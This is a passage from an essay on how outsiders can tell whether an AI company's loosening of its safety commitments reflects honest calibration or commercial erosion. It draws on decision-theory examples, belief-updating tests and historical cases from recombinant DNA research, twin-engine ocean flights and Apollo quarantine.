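A small calculation shows how much depends on that reliability. Suppose that releasing a model brings 10 units of benefit and a catastrophe would do 120 units of harm. Later evidence will put the chance of a catastrophe at either 5 percent or 15 percent, and when the company writes its policy, it considers these equally likely.

If the chance of harm is 5 percent, the expected harm is 6 and release has a net gain of 4. If the chance is 15 percent, the expected harm is 18 and release has a net loss of 8. Release breaks even at 10 divided by 120, or about 8.3 percent. The company could forbid release outright, judge each case honestly, or judge each case under pressure that makes it estimate every risk at half its true size.

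| Policy | If the risk is 5% | If the risk is 15% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest judgement | Releases: +4 | Holds back: 0 | +2 |
| Judgement that halves the risk | Releases: +4 | Releases: −8 | −2 |

Honest judgement does better than the ban, which is consistent with the argument against commitments. Under pressure, however, the company estimates the risk at 2.5 or 7.5 percent, finds both acceptable, and releases either way, so the evidence does not affect its decision. The ban does better than this biased judgement, because the bias lowers the average result by 4, while honest use of the evidence adds only 2. If the company does not know whether it will give in to the pressure, it should prefer the ban only if it thinks giving in is more likely than not.

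The result also depends on how clear the evidence is. If the two possible risks were 1 and 19 percent, the biased company could halve them and still make the right decisions, because 9.5 percent is above the break-even point. It would gain 4.4 on average, the same as an honest company, and a ban would forfeit that gain. If the risks were 9 and 11 percent, an honest company would never release, so a ban would forfeit nothing, while the biased company would release in both cases and lose 2 on average. A company therefore has most reason to bind itself where it expects ambiguous results, as Anthropic faced with its threshold for AI research.

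The company doesn't even need to misread the evidence. Suppose it estimates the 15 percent risk correctly but would bear only half the cost of a catastrophe, with the public bearing the rest. It would compare a gain of 10 with an expected loss of 9, and release. (Someone who thinks that no commercial benefit could justify a 5 percent chance of disaster will reject all these sums, including the honest company's.)

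A complete ban is a crude remedy. A company that knew it would estimate every risk at half its true size could add a margin, as Perry's objection suggests, and release only when its own estimate came out below 4 percent. It would then make the same decisions as the honest judge. But a company under pressure may understate the risks even more, or find reasons to drop the margin. It could instead let reviewers with no stake in the launch decide. Since an unbiased judge does better than both the ban and the biased company, the example supports finding such a judge more than it supports ignoring evidence.

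### What others have relied on

Even someone with perfect judgment may have reason to keep a commitment they would not make today, if other people have acted on it. Heuer, discussing Raz, gives the example of promising someone a lift home after work. The other person now relies on the lift, which gives the driver a new reason to provide it. Suppose the driver offered because he thought the walk to the bus stop was dangerous, and then learns that it is safe. He still has a reason to drive his passenger home, because she relied on his promise and let the last bus leave without her.

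People may rely on an AI company's commitments when they make decisions. An engineer might turn down another job because the company promised to put safety first, or a legislator might shelve a bill because the company promised to stop at a certain point. If the company later learns that its models are less dangerous than it thought, the engineer has still lost the other job and the legislator has still lost the time.

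Agreements between people who act at different times also depend on this kind of reliability. In his 2003 paper, Holton considers two people who would both gain if each did something onerous for the other. Once the first has acted, the second has what he wanted and no selfish reason to do his part. The first can foresee this, so she never starts, and neither gains. Holton concludes that people need to be disposed not to reconsider such agreements, and to be known for it. In his lecture notes, he adds that we teach children not to reconsider once they have promised or knowingly led someone to rely on them.

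Other people's reliance on a promise is not always enough reason to keep it, as the example of the relative who urgently needs help shows. How much their reliance matters also depends on what the promise led them to expect. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments reserved the right to change their approaches, so anyone who relied on a particular threshold had some warning that it might change. People had better grounds for relying on the companies' promise to publish changes and the reasons for them.

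Some philosophers think a promisor owes even less. *Promises as protected reasons* (Faggion, 2025) describes a dissenting view that he only has to warn the other person before she acts on the promise. If that is right, a company may drop a commitment as long as it announces the change before anyone has relied on it. The announcement would come too late for the engineer and the legislator, who have already relied on the commitment.

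People can also release someone from a promise, which matters most when the promise was made in ignorance. Suppose a company commits itself to an expensive safeguard against a certain attack, and researchers then prove the attack impossible. The people who relied on the commitment wanted protection from the attack, so they lose nothing without the safeguard and would presumably agree to drop it. They would have no such reason to agree if the attack were still possible and the safeguard had merely become more expensive. When the commitment is to the public, no single person can give that consent, and a company that gives it on the public's behalf has an interest in the decision. It can at least publish the proof and let the people who relied on the commitment object.

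## How to tell calibration from erosion

People who relied on a commitment need to tell calibration from erosion to object sensibly when it changes. Calibration corrects the commitment's factual assumptions while keeping the same level of protection. Erosion allows more risk without evidence that the danger is smaller, through either a revision or a breach that no one challenges. Both can produce the same new text. A developer might raise a capability threshold because experiments showed that novices fail at a step it had thought was easy, or because its safeguards were behind schedule. It could cite the experiments in either case.

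The most direct test is whether a change preserves the promised level of safety. Suppose a company has promised that no release will carry more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. It can change its thresholds and tests as often as it likes, and outsiders can still ask it to show that each release stays within that limit.

Even this test can mislead. If the company goes from four releases a year to forty, each exactly at the risk limit, the yearly chance of a catastrophe rises from 0.4 percent to about 4 percent, although every release complies. A commitment to "acceptable" risk is even easier to erode without changing its wording, because a company can accept more risk and still call it acceptable. But changing the accepted level of risk isn't always wrong. A legislature might openly decide that a cure for a common disease justifies somewhat more danger. That would be erosion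 in the strict sense, since nobody has learned that the danger is smaller, but the people who bear the risk might vote for it.

Since most companies have left their protected level vague, outsiders usually have to judge from how a company makes and defends its changes.

### Reasons and timing

The reason a company gives for changing a commitment is the first thing to examine. If it says an ability is less dangerous than it had thought, others can check that claim, but saying that a safeguard is too expensive or can't be finished in time gives them no evidence about the danger.

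A company can still have good reason to relax a commitment because it is too burdensome or impossible to meet. A filter meant to block questions about weapons might also block vaccine researchers and delay their work by months. That delay harms the public, and the company may have assumed the harm would be small when it decided what risk was worth taking. If a policy requires a test that nobody can run, it rests on a false assumption, and dropping the test gives up nothing as long as the company replaces it with something equally protective. Conversely, a true fact about the danger can be a pretext, as when a company commissions ten studies and accurately cites only the two that reassured it.

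Timing is another clue. A change made long before any model nears the threshold is less suspicious than one made in the week of a launch, when pressure can bias judgement. But a late change can also rest on better evidence. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith asks whether to trust what we think at a distance or up close. Someone with a flying phobia should trust the estimate she made before boarding, but in general Carlsmith puts more trust in his future self, who will have more data. Similarly, nobody can test an AI model that doesn't exist yet, so the best evidence about a threshold may arrive just as a model reaches it. An early change can also be erosion, because a company that knows its own training plans can raise a threshold a year before it builds the model that would have crossed it.

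Comparing the date a commitment changed with the date of the evidence helps distinguish calibration from erosion. If a company had the evidence for a year and acted on it only when a launch was near, the launch probably explains the change.

### Standards of proof

In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of women condemned as witches, described how their accusers reasoned. They concluded that a woman was guilty if she had led a bad life, and also if she had led a good one, because witches pretend to be virtuous. Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses the case in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) and points out that if a good life is evidence of witchcraft, a bad life has to be evidence against it. A company would be making the accusers' mistake if it accepted every reassuring test result and blamed every alarming one on the test's design.

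People who worry about AI can make the opposite mistake. Carlsmith recalls overhearing one of them say he would accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort". By that rule, no empirical evidence could reassure the man.

When a company loosens a rule, an outsider can check for erosion by asking whether the company would have tightened it on equally good evidence pointing the other way. If one study with forty volunteers was enough to raise a threshold, a similar study with the opposite result should be enough to lower it.

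If a company can end a delay at any time but can't undo a release, it makes sense to require more evidence for loosening a commitment than for tightening it. Similarly, a regulator may suspend a drug after a few reports of serious side effects but won't approve one after a few reports of recoveries. Anthropic's 2025 policy followed this approach by treating a threshold as crossed when doubt remained unresolved. Unequal standards are suspicious when they make loosening easier than tightening, or when the company sets them after seeing the results.

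### Who decides and who gains

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which firms can adopt a powerful new technology, such as generative AI, that may turn out to have disastrous uses. The firms tend to adopt it too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman note that widespread disinformation could be disastrous for democracy yet profitable for social media platforms. When a company loosens a safety commitment, the change therefore deserves more scrutiny if it benefits the company than if it costs the company money.

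Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, ask what a regulator should do about a firm like this when the firm may also know more about the technology than the regulator does. Their solution is a cap on how far the firm can scale the technology up, which the regulator moves as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose itself, given what it knows. The firm can stay below the cap but not exceed it, so its private knowledge can only make it more cautious than the rule requires. In practice, a firm that wanted a higher cap would have to show the regulator its evidence.

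Still, interested parties are often right. A drug company gains if a regulator approves a higher dose, and it may also have run the trial that shows the dose is safe. Disinterested reviewers can be wrong, especially if they see only the data the company selected. A company's interest in a change is a reason to check its evidence carefully, but not evidence that the change is a mistake.

### Changes that come out the same way

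If a company keeps revising its rules in its own favour, people naturally suspect that it isn't just following the evidence. Some mathematics supports this suspicion, though less than it first seems to.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its new model could help a novice make a weapon. It is about to run a study, and it thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the result will be reassuring, in which case it would lower its estimate to 1 percent. These numbers fix what it must believe if the result is alarming. If the model is dangerous, the study will either reassure or alarm the developer, so the chance of danger is the sum of the two possibilities:

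chance of danger now = (chance after a reassuring result × probability of that result) + (chance after an alarming result × probability of that result)

With the developer's numbers, 10 percent equals 90 percent of 1 percent plus 10 percent of the unknown figure, so the unknown figure must be 91 percent.

The right-hand side of the equation is the average of the beliefs the developer might hold after the study, weighted by how likely it now thinks each one is. That average must equal its current belief. Yudkowsky calls this rule the conservation of expected evidence. If the developer expected its estimate to be lower on average after the study, it would already have a reason to lower that estimate. The rule also applies to a long series of studies.

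Honest people can sometimes predict which way they will change their minds. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99 percent sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. She should be 99 percent sure that reading it will make her more confident. The developer is likewise 90 percent sure that its estimate will fall. But the expected change is zero, because a 90 percent chance of a reassuring result that lowers the estimate by 9 points balances a 10 percent chance of an alarming one that raises it by 81.

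The rule also limits how likely someone can think it is that they will become much more worried. Carlsmith notes that nobody should see more than a 10 percent chance that their estimate will ever rise tenfold. If someone now puts a danger at 1 percent, a 10 percent chance of reaching 10 percent already averages out to 1 percent, even if their estimate falls to zero in every other case. No similar limit applies to falls. The same person can be 99 percent sure that the danger will turn out to be nothing, so most of what they learn about an unlikely danger should reassure them.

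Sometimes people can predict that their estimate of a risk will probably rise. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, people in a boat think there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10 percent chance that, if there is one, it is big enough to kill them. Their risk of dying is therefore 8 percent. If there is no waterfall, they will see a sign saying so a mile downstream. They expect to see no sign, which would raise their estimate to 10 percent, though they would still expect to survive. AI developers could similarly grow more worried as their models gain abilities, until they find out how much harm those abilities can do. Honest developers might therefore tighten their rules several times in a row.

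### Counting revisions and measuring them

If each revision were equally likely to loosen or tighten a policy, independently of the others, counting the loosenings would be informative. Ten revisions can come out in 1,024 different sequences, of which 56 contain eight or more loosenings (45 contain eight, ten contain nine, and one contains ten). A company with that record would look biased, because it would occur by chance about 5.5 percent of the time.

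But eight loosenings in ten look surprising almost entirely because we assumed that loosening and tightening were equally likely. If each revision followed a study like the developer's, with a 90 percent chance of good news, eight or more loosenings in ten would happen 93 percent of the time. The developer would need 28 reassuring results in a row before the run was as unlikely as eight loosenings in ten would be under equal chances. A count gives every change the same weight, but a developer learning honestly about an unlikely danger will mostly find small reassurances and occasionally strong evidence of danger.

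Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, propose a test that takes the size of belief changes into account. They measure movement by adding up the squares of each change in belief, so a big jump counts much more than several small steps. They measure uncertainty by multiplying the probability of an event by the probability that it won't happen, so it is highest at 50 percent and zero at certainty. For anyone who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Someone can change their mind a lot and still pass the test, as long as their uncertainty falls by a corresponding amount on average.

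The developer's study shows how this works.

| | Reassuring result (90% likely) | Alarming result (10% likely) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New estimate of danger | 1% | 91% | 10% |
| Movement of belief | 0.0081 | 0.6561 | 0.0729 |
| Fall in uncertainty | 0.0801 | 0.0081 | 0.0729 |

The averages match only because the alarming result sometimes happens. If every study reassured a developer, its beliefs would move only about a tenth as much as its uncertainty fell. Over many studies, that would mean it was becoming confident too easily. Augenblick and Rabin find that people show this pattern when they have strong confirmation bias, giving too much weight to what they already believe, while people who overreact to news move too much. In the two economists' analysis of predictions by more than three thousand forecasters about nearly 300 geopolitical events, beliefs moved 20 percent more than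 uncertainty fell. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports an experiment in which people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. A company with the same habit would relax too much after a mildly encouraging test and respond too little to a frightening one.

The test can't show erosion from a single run of small changes. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. Suppose ten weeks remain and he has a 50 percent chance of getting through them all without a gaffe. After each quiet week, an honest observer becomes slightly more confident that he will win. Half the time, she raises her estimate ten times in a row and never has to lower it.

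The test is also poor at detecting drift toward one particular conclusion, because it measures whether beliefs move toward or away from 50 percent. It would miss someone who always went from 50 to 75 percent, even though that pattern is plainly irrational. The test needs a lot of data as well. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using it only when total movement is at least 3, which would take about 41 of the developer's studies. Anthropic's nine versions are far too few, and companies seldom attach probabilities to their changes.

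### Rules made strict on purpose

Judging a company by the direction of its revisions has a deeper problem. The conservation rule applies to beliefs, but a safety policy is a rule for action, so it also depends on how bad a mistake would be and how much the company expects to learn.

Two papers from 1974 explain why this matters. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* considers the development of natural areas, and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* considers a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. A planner who is unsure what a forest is worth might compare its expected value with the road's. Henry proved that planners who reason this way choose the irreversible option too often, even if they have no aversion to risk. They ignore that keeping the forest would let them decide again after learning more, a choice they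 lose by cutting it down.

Adapting the example from the previous section shows the size of the effect. Releasing a model brings 10 units of benefit, and a catastrophe would do 120 units of harm. This time the chance of catastrophe is either 2 or 12 percent, with equal probability, and a year of research will reveal which. The average chance is 7 percent, so releasing today has an expected harm of 8.4 and a net gain of 1.6. If the company waits and the chance turns out to be 2 percent, it releases the model and gains 7.6. If the chance is 12 percent, it holds the model back and avoids an expected loss of 4.4. Waiting therefore gains 3.8 on average, 2.2 more than releasing today, so the company should wait unless the delay itself would reduce the gain by more than 2.2.

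The company should therefore forbid release this year, even though release looks worthwhile. A year later it will either lift the ban or keep it. It can't tighten a total ban, so any change will loosen it, although the company's estimate of the danger is as likely to rise to 12 percent as to fall to 2.

Honest learning can also loosen a rule gradually. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, every year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology will cause one. Suppose people start with a 20 percent chance that it will, and that the disaster would take five years to appear on average. After five quiet years the chance is about 8 percent, and after ten it is about 3 percent. The best policy lets more sectors adopt the technology over time, slowly at first and faster once people are fairly sure that it is safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that nobody can undo the scaling up of a technology,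 so even an ideal regulator would only ever raise the cap on it or leave the cap where it was.

This is a strong argument against treating repeatedly loosened commitments as proof of erosion. It is also convenient for companies, since almost any retreat can look in hindsight like the planned relaxation of a cautious first rule. But the argument holds only under certain conditions, and outsiders can check whether a particular company meets them.

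The company must have had something to learn by waiting. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains that delay gains nothing if it can't resolve the uncertainty. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, considers the opposite case, in which the argument for waiting can disappear because only the irreversible step produces the information, as might happen with the release of genetically modified organisms. AI falls in between, since developers can run laboratory studies before a release but discover some kinds of misuse only afterwards. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both kinds of learning, which is why their cap rises in stages. A company that claims it was strict on purpose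 should be able to explain what it was waiting to find out and what it found.

Years without a disaster are evidence for relaxing a safeguard only if a disaster had a real chance to occur. If a company has kept strong filters on its models and nobody has used the models to build a weapon, the filters may be the reason, and it would be a mistake to remove them because of that record. Before the Challenger accident in 1986, NASA managers were reassured because earlier shuttle flights had returned safely with damaged seals.

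Bad results also have to affect the company's decision. The company in the example lifts its ban if the risk is 2 percent and keeps it if the risk is 12 percent. If it would have released the model either way, the research was for show. Outsiders can't see what a company would have done, but over several years they may see what it did after studies found a high risk.

A company can relax a deliberately strict rule until the risk reaches the level it originally meant to accept, but going further needs a different justification. The room to loosen may be small. The OECD chapter cites research on Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that the value of waiting for information justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. The chapter also warns that delay can itself do permanent damage, as when the climate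 warms while governments wait for better science. A company can't assume that a rule was the right starting point just because it was the strictest.

Calibration is easier to tell from erosion if the company explained its reasoning beforehand. For example, it could write that it set a threshold low because it did not know whether novices could manage a certain laboratory step, and that it would raise the threshold if most of them failed. A general warning that early policies are prototypes, like Karnofsky's, is honest but too vague to help, because it would fit any later change.

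### Small samples and disputed labels

A count of revisions can still be a reason to look more closely at a company, but it is imprecise, partly because revisions are rarely independent. In *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), Nordhaus examined forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found that in fifty of fifty-one tests, revisions tended to be followed by others in the same direction. Forecasters seem to take in news slowly and correct themselves a little at a time. Similarly, a company that started with a threshold far too strict might loosen it four times in response to a single discovery. Correcting it so slowly would be a fault, but a different one from giving way to commercial pressure.

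People can also disagree about what counts as a loosening. When Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels, it added an earlier warning point, but it may also have moved some protections to the later level. In a record of eight loosenings in ten changes, one reader might decide that one loosening was really a tightening. An honest company equally likely to loosen or tighten its rules with each change would produce seven or more loosenings in ten 17 percent of the time. Another reader might treat three of the eight as parts of one decision, leaving six loosenings in eight changes. The same company would produce six or more about 14 percent of the time. Both choices are reasonable and make the record look unremarkable.

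Critics who check many companies can also find one that looks guilty by chance. If twelve developers each revised their policies ten times, and each revision was equally likely to loosen or tighten the policy, there would be a 49 percent chance that at least one developer loosened its policy eight or more times.

Readers who want a fairer count could label each change as a tightening or a loosening without knowing which company made it or what that company was about to release, and publish the cases they disagreed on. They would still need to weigh the changes by importance, because if a company tightened nine definitions and deleted its promise to halt, only one of its ten changes would count as a loosening.

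## Safety rules rightly relaxed after new evidence

Biologists, aviation regulators and NASA have each relaxed a safety rule after learning more about a danger, and the disasters they feared have not followed. That doesn't prove they were right to relax it, because reckless decisions can also end without harm. To judge them fairly, we need to know what evidence they had at the time, who weighed it, and whether they would have made the rule stricter if the evidence had shown more danger.

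### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a gene out of one organism and splice it into another, usually the bacterium *E. coli*. Some researchers wanted to splice in genes from viruses that cause tumours. Because some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut, altered bacteria that escaped might colonise people and spread cancer in a way that no virus had. In July 1974 a group of leading researchers asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments, though they conceded they had no evidence of any hazard.

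In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, California, to discuss "appropriate ways to deal with the potential biohazards" of recombinant DNA (*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, 1975). They agreed almost unanimously that every experiment should include both physical containment, such as sealed cabinets, and biological containment, meaning host bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research, issued guidelines along these lines in 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to one with airlocks, and prohibited some experiments, including work with the genes for powerful toxins.

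Researchers had to do some of the experiments to find out how dangerous they were. An NIH team that included Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe chose to test them with polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can give newborn hamsters tumours. In a maximum-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, they inserted the virus's complete DNA into *E. coli*, gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection, and later checked the animals' blood for antibodies, which would reveal an infection.

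Mice given bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not become infected. The DNA still worked, because it could infect mice once the researchers cut it free from the surrounding bacterial DNA. Injected material with two copies joined end to end infected some mice, but far less readily than the virus does. Putting this virus into a bacterium therefore seemed to make it much less dangerous, contrary to the original fear.

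Other evidence also supported relaxing the rules. Infectious disease specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain, K-12, was too weak to be turned into an epidemic germ by accident. By 1978, American researchers had also completed more than 250 studies in which they built and grew recombinant molecules.

A committee made up largely of scientists helped the NIH judge this evidence. Before issuing the first guidelines, the NIH had also consulted lawyers, ethicists, and consumer and environmental advisers at an open meeting. In a major revision in December 1978, it lowered the containment levels for many experiments, and it then revised the guidelines about every three months. By the early 1980s it had exempted most work with K-12. It kept local safety committees, central review of unusual experiments and strict containment for dangerous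 organisms.

Critics thought that biologists were judging the risks of their own work, and transcripts from the planning of the safety experiments give this criticism some support. Grist, an environmental magazine, reports that the historian Susan Wright accused scientists of choosing weakened bacteria partly for political reasons. One participant conceded that testing known pathogens would make more scientific sense but thought it was the wrong direction politically. Another said, "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology", and someone hoped for a "slick New York Times kind of experiment".

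Testing a weakened strain is a fair way to find out whether experiments with that strain are safe. It can't show that a hardier strain would be safe too, so the charge matters most for the later exemptions. Grist adds that the weakened bacteria gave some animals tumours and that the disturbing results never reached a major journal. The claim about publication is hard to accept, since the team published its mouse experiments in *Science* in 1979, including the infections from double copies, and later published a paper on tumours in hamsters. But according to Grist, the research was called "perfectly safe" at an NIH press conference in 1979. That went well beyond what tests on one mouse virus could establish, since they couldn't show what would happen if gut bacteria started making a hormone.

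The clean record of the 250 studies was also weaker evidence than it looked. Researchers had done them under containment, which may have prevented accidents, and four years is too short to rule out a slow-developing disease such as cancer. The record from later years is stronger evidence because far more people were doing the work, with fewer precautions.

The relaxation fits the Asilomar scientists' own reasoning well, since they had been strict because they knew so little, and they then paid for research on the point that worried them most. The reasons for loosening the rules concerned the danger, not the considerable inconvenience. The timing weakens the case slightly, because the big revision came about three months before the first polyoma papers appeared, so people outside the NIH had to judge it mainly on the other evidence. Nobody had stated a limit on the risk, so it is impossible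 to show that the risk stayed within one. The case plainly fails on independence, because the NIH both promoted the research and wrote the rules for it. The 1978 revision helped a little by requiring local committees to include people from outside the institution.

### Twin-engine airliners over oceans

American regulators long kept twin-engine airliners close to airports because an engine failure would leave them with only one working engine. *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985), a Federal Aviation Administration circular, traces the rule to 1936, when airlines had to show that there were landing fields at least every 100 miles along a route. By the jet age, the rule required twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes of an adequate airport at their one-engine speed, over land as well as sea.

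The rule always let the FAA grant exceptions, and in 1977 the agency allowed some flights over the Caribbean to fly up to 75 minutes from an airport. Airlines then wanted to fly twin-engine planes from the United States to Europe. Jet engines had become much more reliable than the piston engines regulators had written the rule for, and new twins could fly as far as many older aircraft with three or four engines.

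The 1985 circular raised the limit to 120 minutes for airlines that qualified. Unusually for a safety rule, it clearly stated the level of safety to be protected, which was that long flights on two engines had to be about as safe as those on three or four. The FAA also required that the chance of losing both engines to unrelated causes be no more than one in 100 million per hour.

The evidence came from aircraft already in service. Before approving a combination of aircraft and engine, the FAA normally wanted 250,000 hours of engine use across the world's airlines, with a record of every shutdown in flight and its cause. Most of these hours could come from ordinary routes, where a pilot who lost an engine could land nearby. This let the FAA estimate how often engines would fail over an ocean before it allowed passenger flights across one.

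In 1988 the FAA raised the limit again, to 180 minutes. FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), which turned the policy into formal regulations, explains what each step required. ("ETOPS" is the usual name for these flights.)

| Maximum time from an airport | Engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Experience the airline needed | Estimated chance of losing both engines, per flight hour |
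|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | About 0.05 | 12 months with that aircraft and engine | 1 in 100 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 or less | 12 months at 120 minutes | 1 in 420 million |

The last column is a simple estimate, not the FAA's own model. At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, each engine has a 0.00005 chance of stopping in any hour. Either engine might stop first, and the other would then have to stop during the two-hour diversion:

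2 × 0.00005 × 0.00005 × 2 = 0.00000001

That is one in 100 million, exactly the limit in the circular. Allowing three-hour diversions with the same engines would have made the risk 50% higher. The FAA instead asked for engines that failed less than half as often, which brought the estimated risk down to about a quarter of the limit. By this measure, passengers were safer even though they flew further from airports.

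FAA specialists judged the evidence, using data from manufacturers and airlines. Under the 1985 circular, if reliability fell below an acceptable level, the local FAA office was either to ensure that the airline fixed the problem promptly or to withdraw its authorisation.

By 2007 the FAA had explained more carefully how it would use this power. An airline with 100 twins, each flying ten hours a day, could have seven engine shutdowns in a year and stay below a rate of 0.01 per 1,000 engine hours. An airline with ten such aircraft would exceed that rate after a single shutdown and stay above it for a year. The FAA promised not to revoke approval just because of a high rate. It would ask the airline to investigate, and could shorten the permitted distance or revoke approval if it found a common cause or a systemic problem in the airline's programme. This was a sensible way to handle small samples,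 though it gave the FAA discretion that an airline could try to exploit.

The FAA kept most of the protections and added others. Airlines still had to identify airports for each flight where the plane could land in acceptable weather, and carry enough fuel to reach one after losing both an engine and cabin pressure. Aircraft needed at least three independent sources of electrical power and a system that could suppress a cargo fire for the length of the longest diversion plus 15 minutes.

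Some people in aviation doubted that two engines could ever be enough. According to an often-repeated story, Lynn Helms, who ran the FAA in the early 1980s, told Boeing it would be a cold day in hell before he let twins fly long routes over water. Later experience removed much of the reason for that doubt. These flights increased from under 1,000 a month in 1985 to over 1,000 a day in 2004, while the engine shutdown rate fell by more than half. Airlines had reached a rate of 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, at which Defense Daily calculated that about one in 6,200 eight-hour flights on a twin would involve a shutdown.

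A better objection is that both engines can stop for the same reason, which the estimate above ignores. In 1983 a twin-engine airliner landed in North America without power because the ground crew had loaded too little fuel. In 2001 another glided to an airport in the eastern Atlantic after a fuel leak the crew had not noticed. The FAA wrote that it was "extremely lucky" that both had landed safely. Even reliable engines stop without fuel, so the shutdown rates would not have revealed this risk. The 2007 rule required a low-fuel alert, but let existing twin-engine types seek approval for up to 180 minutes without one.

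Some of the later extensions also look less principled than the first two. The 1985 circular allowed certain airlines 138 minutes. The FAA dropped this option when it introduced the 180-minute limit, then restored it in 1994 because it saw a need. In 2000, at the industry's request, it allowed 207 minutes on North Pacific routes when weather or airport conditions ruled out the normal limit. Airport closures give airlines a reason to want a longer limit, but they aren't evidence that it is safe. For the Boeing 777, the FAA also accepted design analysis and rigorous tests in place of the usual service record. These may have been just as good, but they meant regulators relied on predictions about a new aircraft.

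The FAA also tightened the rules in 2007, when it extended many of them to passenger aircraft with three or four engines on routes more than 180 minutes from an airport. Operators objected that 35 years of experience had shown such rules to be unnecessary. The FAA replied that more aircraft were flying over remote regions, while some of the airports they might have diverted to had closed. It also cited a Boeing study of a modern four-engine aircraft on a 16-hour flight. If the cabin lost pressure between about 7 and 12.5 hours after take-off, the aircraft would have to descend, which would reduce its range, and it would not have enough fuel to reach its destination or return. The FAA required more fuel based on that finding, but exempted cargo flights on three- and four-engine aircraft from most of the rule because it could not justify the cost.

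This relaxation comes closest of the three to pure calibration. It had a stated level of safety to protect and a measurable way to check it, and evidence could tighten or loosen the rules. Its weakest point is industry influence. Airlines pressed for the changes, and a group of more than 50 representatives, including airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions and accident victims' family groups, drafted the proposal that the FAA published largely unchanged in 2003.

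### The quarantine of Apollo crews

Before the first Moon landings, scientists could not rule out that the Moon had microbes. In 1962 the astronomer Carl Sagan warned of a remote chance that astronauts would bring back organisms that could destroy life on Earth (Carter, 2001, *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs*). In 1964 a conference of health, agriculture, wildlife and space officials recommended isolating the crews for at least three weeks and examining the rocks behind strict biological barriers. NASA built a laboratory in Houston for this purpose, and an interagency committee oversaw the arrangements.

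NASA tested lunar material on many kinds of plants and animals and tried to grow microbes from it. NASA's *Biomedical Results of Apollo* reports that each investigation used about 500 grams. Scientists found no living organisms in the samples from Apollo 11, 12 or 14. (Apollo 13 did not land on the Moon.) Some plants grew faster with lunar soil, but this turned out not to involve any organism.

The interagency committee judged these results with advice from the Space Science Board, a panel of the National Academy of Sciences. Compton's *Where No Man Has Gone Before* (1989), a NASA history, shows that they took their time. Early in 1970 the committee thought the astronauts' quarantine was unnecessary and wanted to end it. The board preferred to keep it for Apollo 13, which was going to highlands unlike the plains where the first two crews had landed. After that mission failed, NASA kept the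 quarantine for Apollo 14 because its crew planned to take a deep core of soil, which might differ from the surface. Apollo 14 went to the site intended for Apollo 13, so its samples could settle both questions.

NASA ended the quarantine in April 1971. It kept some biological testing of the samples but cut the number of tests on Apollo 15 material to a third, and later reduced it again. The committee continued its work until the end of the Apollo programme.

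NASA weighed the evidence carefully before ending the quarantine. Astronauts and scientists disliked the quarantine, and NASA could have ended it a year earlier with the committee's support, but it waited until it had answered specific questions that were still open. A few samples could not prove that the whole Moon was sterile, but they greatly strengthened scientists' existing belief that a place without air or liquid water would be lifeless.

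But the quarantine had never worked properly. The original plan was to lift the spacecraft onto a ship with the astronauts still inside. In October 1966 NASA found that no American aircraft carrier had a crane rated to do this in high seas, so the crew would have to climb out in the ocean. The National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002) says the committee accepted the change on the grounds that filters would clean the cabin air during the journey home and the crew could wear isolation suits. This reasoning took too little account of loose lunar dust.

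By 1968 the committee had returned to the problem and had also noticed that the capsule would vent air into the atmosphere on its way down. NASA decided that a 30-pound filter would be too heavy. Its plans also allowed staff to break quarantine if an astronaut had a medical emergency that the laboratory could not handle, which might have included an illness caused by a lunar microbe.

Containment also failed inside the laboratory. During the Apollo 11 quarantine, Compton reports, a torn glove exposed two technicians to lunar material, and a leaking steriliser exposed four more people. A photo technician, already in quarantine, got black dust all over his hand when he picked up a film magazine that Buzz Aldrin had dropped on the Moon. *Cosmic luck*, Scoles's article about research by the historian Dagomar Degroot, gives the number of exposed workers as 24. Degroot found that officials had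 largely hidden the failures from the public. After Apollo 12, a cut glove sent 11 people into quarantine, while others who had been exposed fled before the guards arrived.

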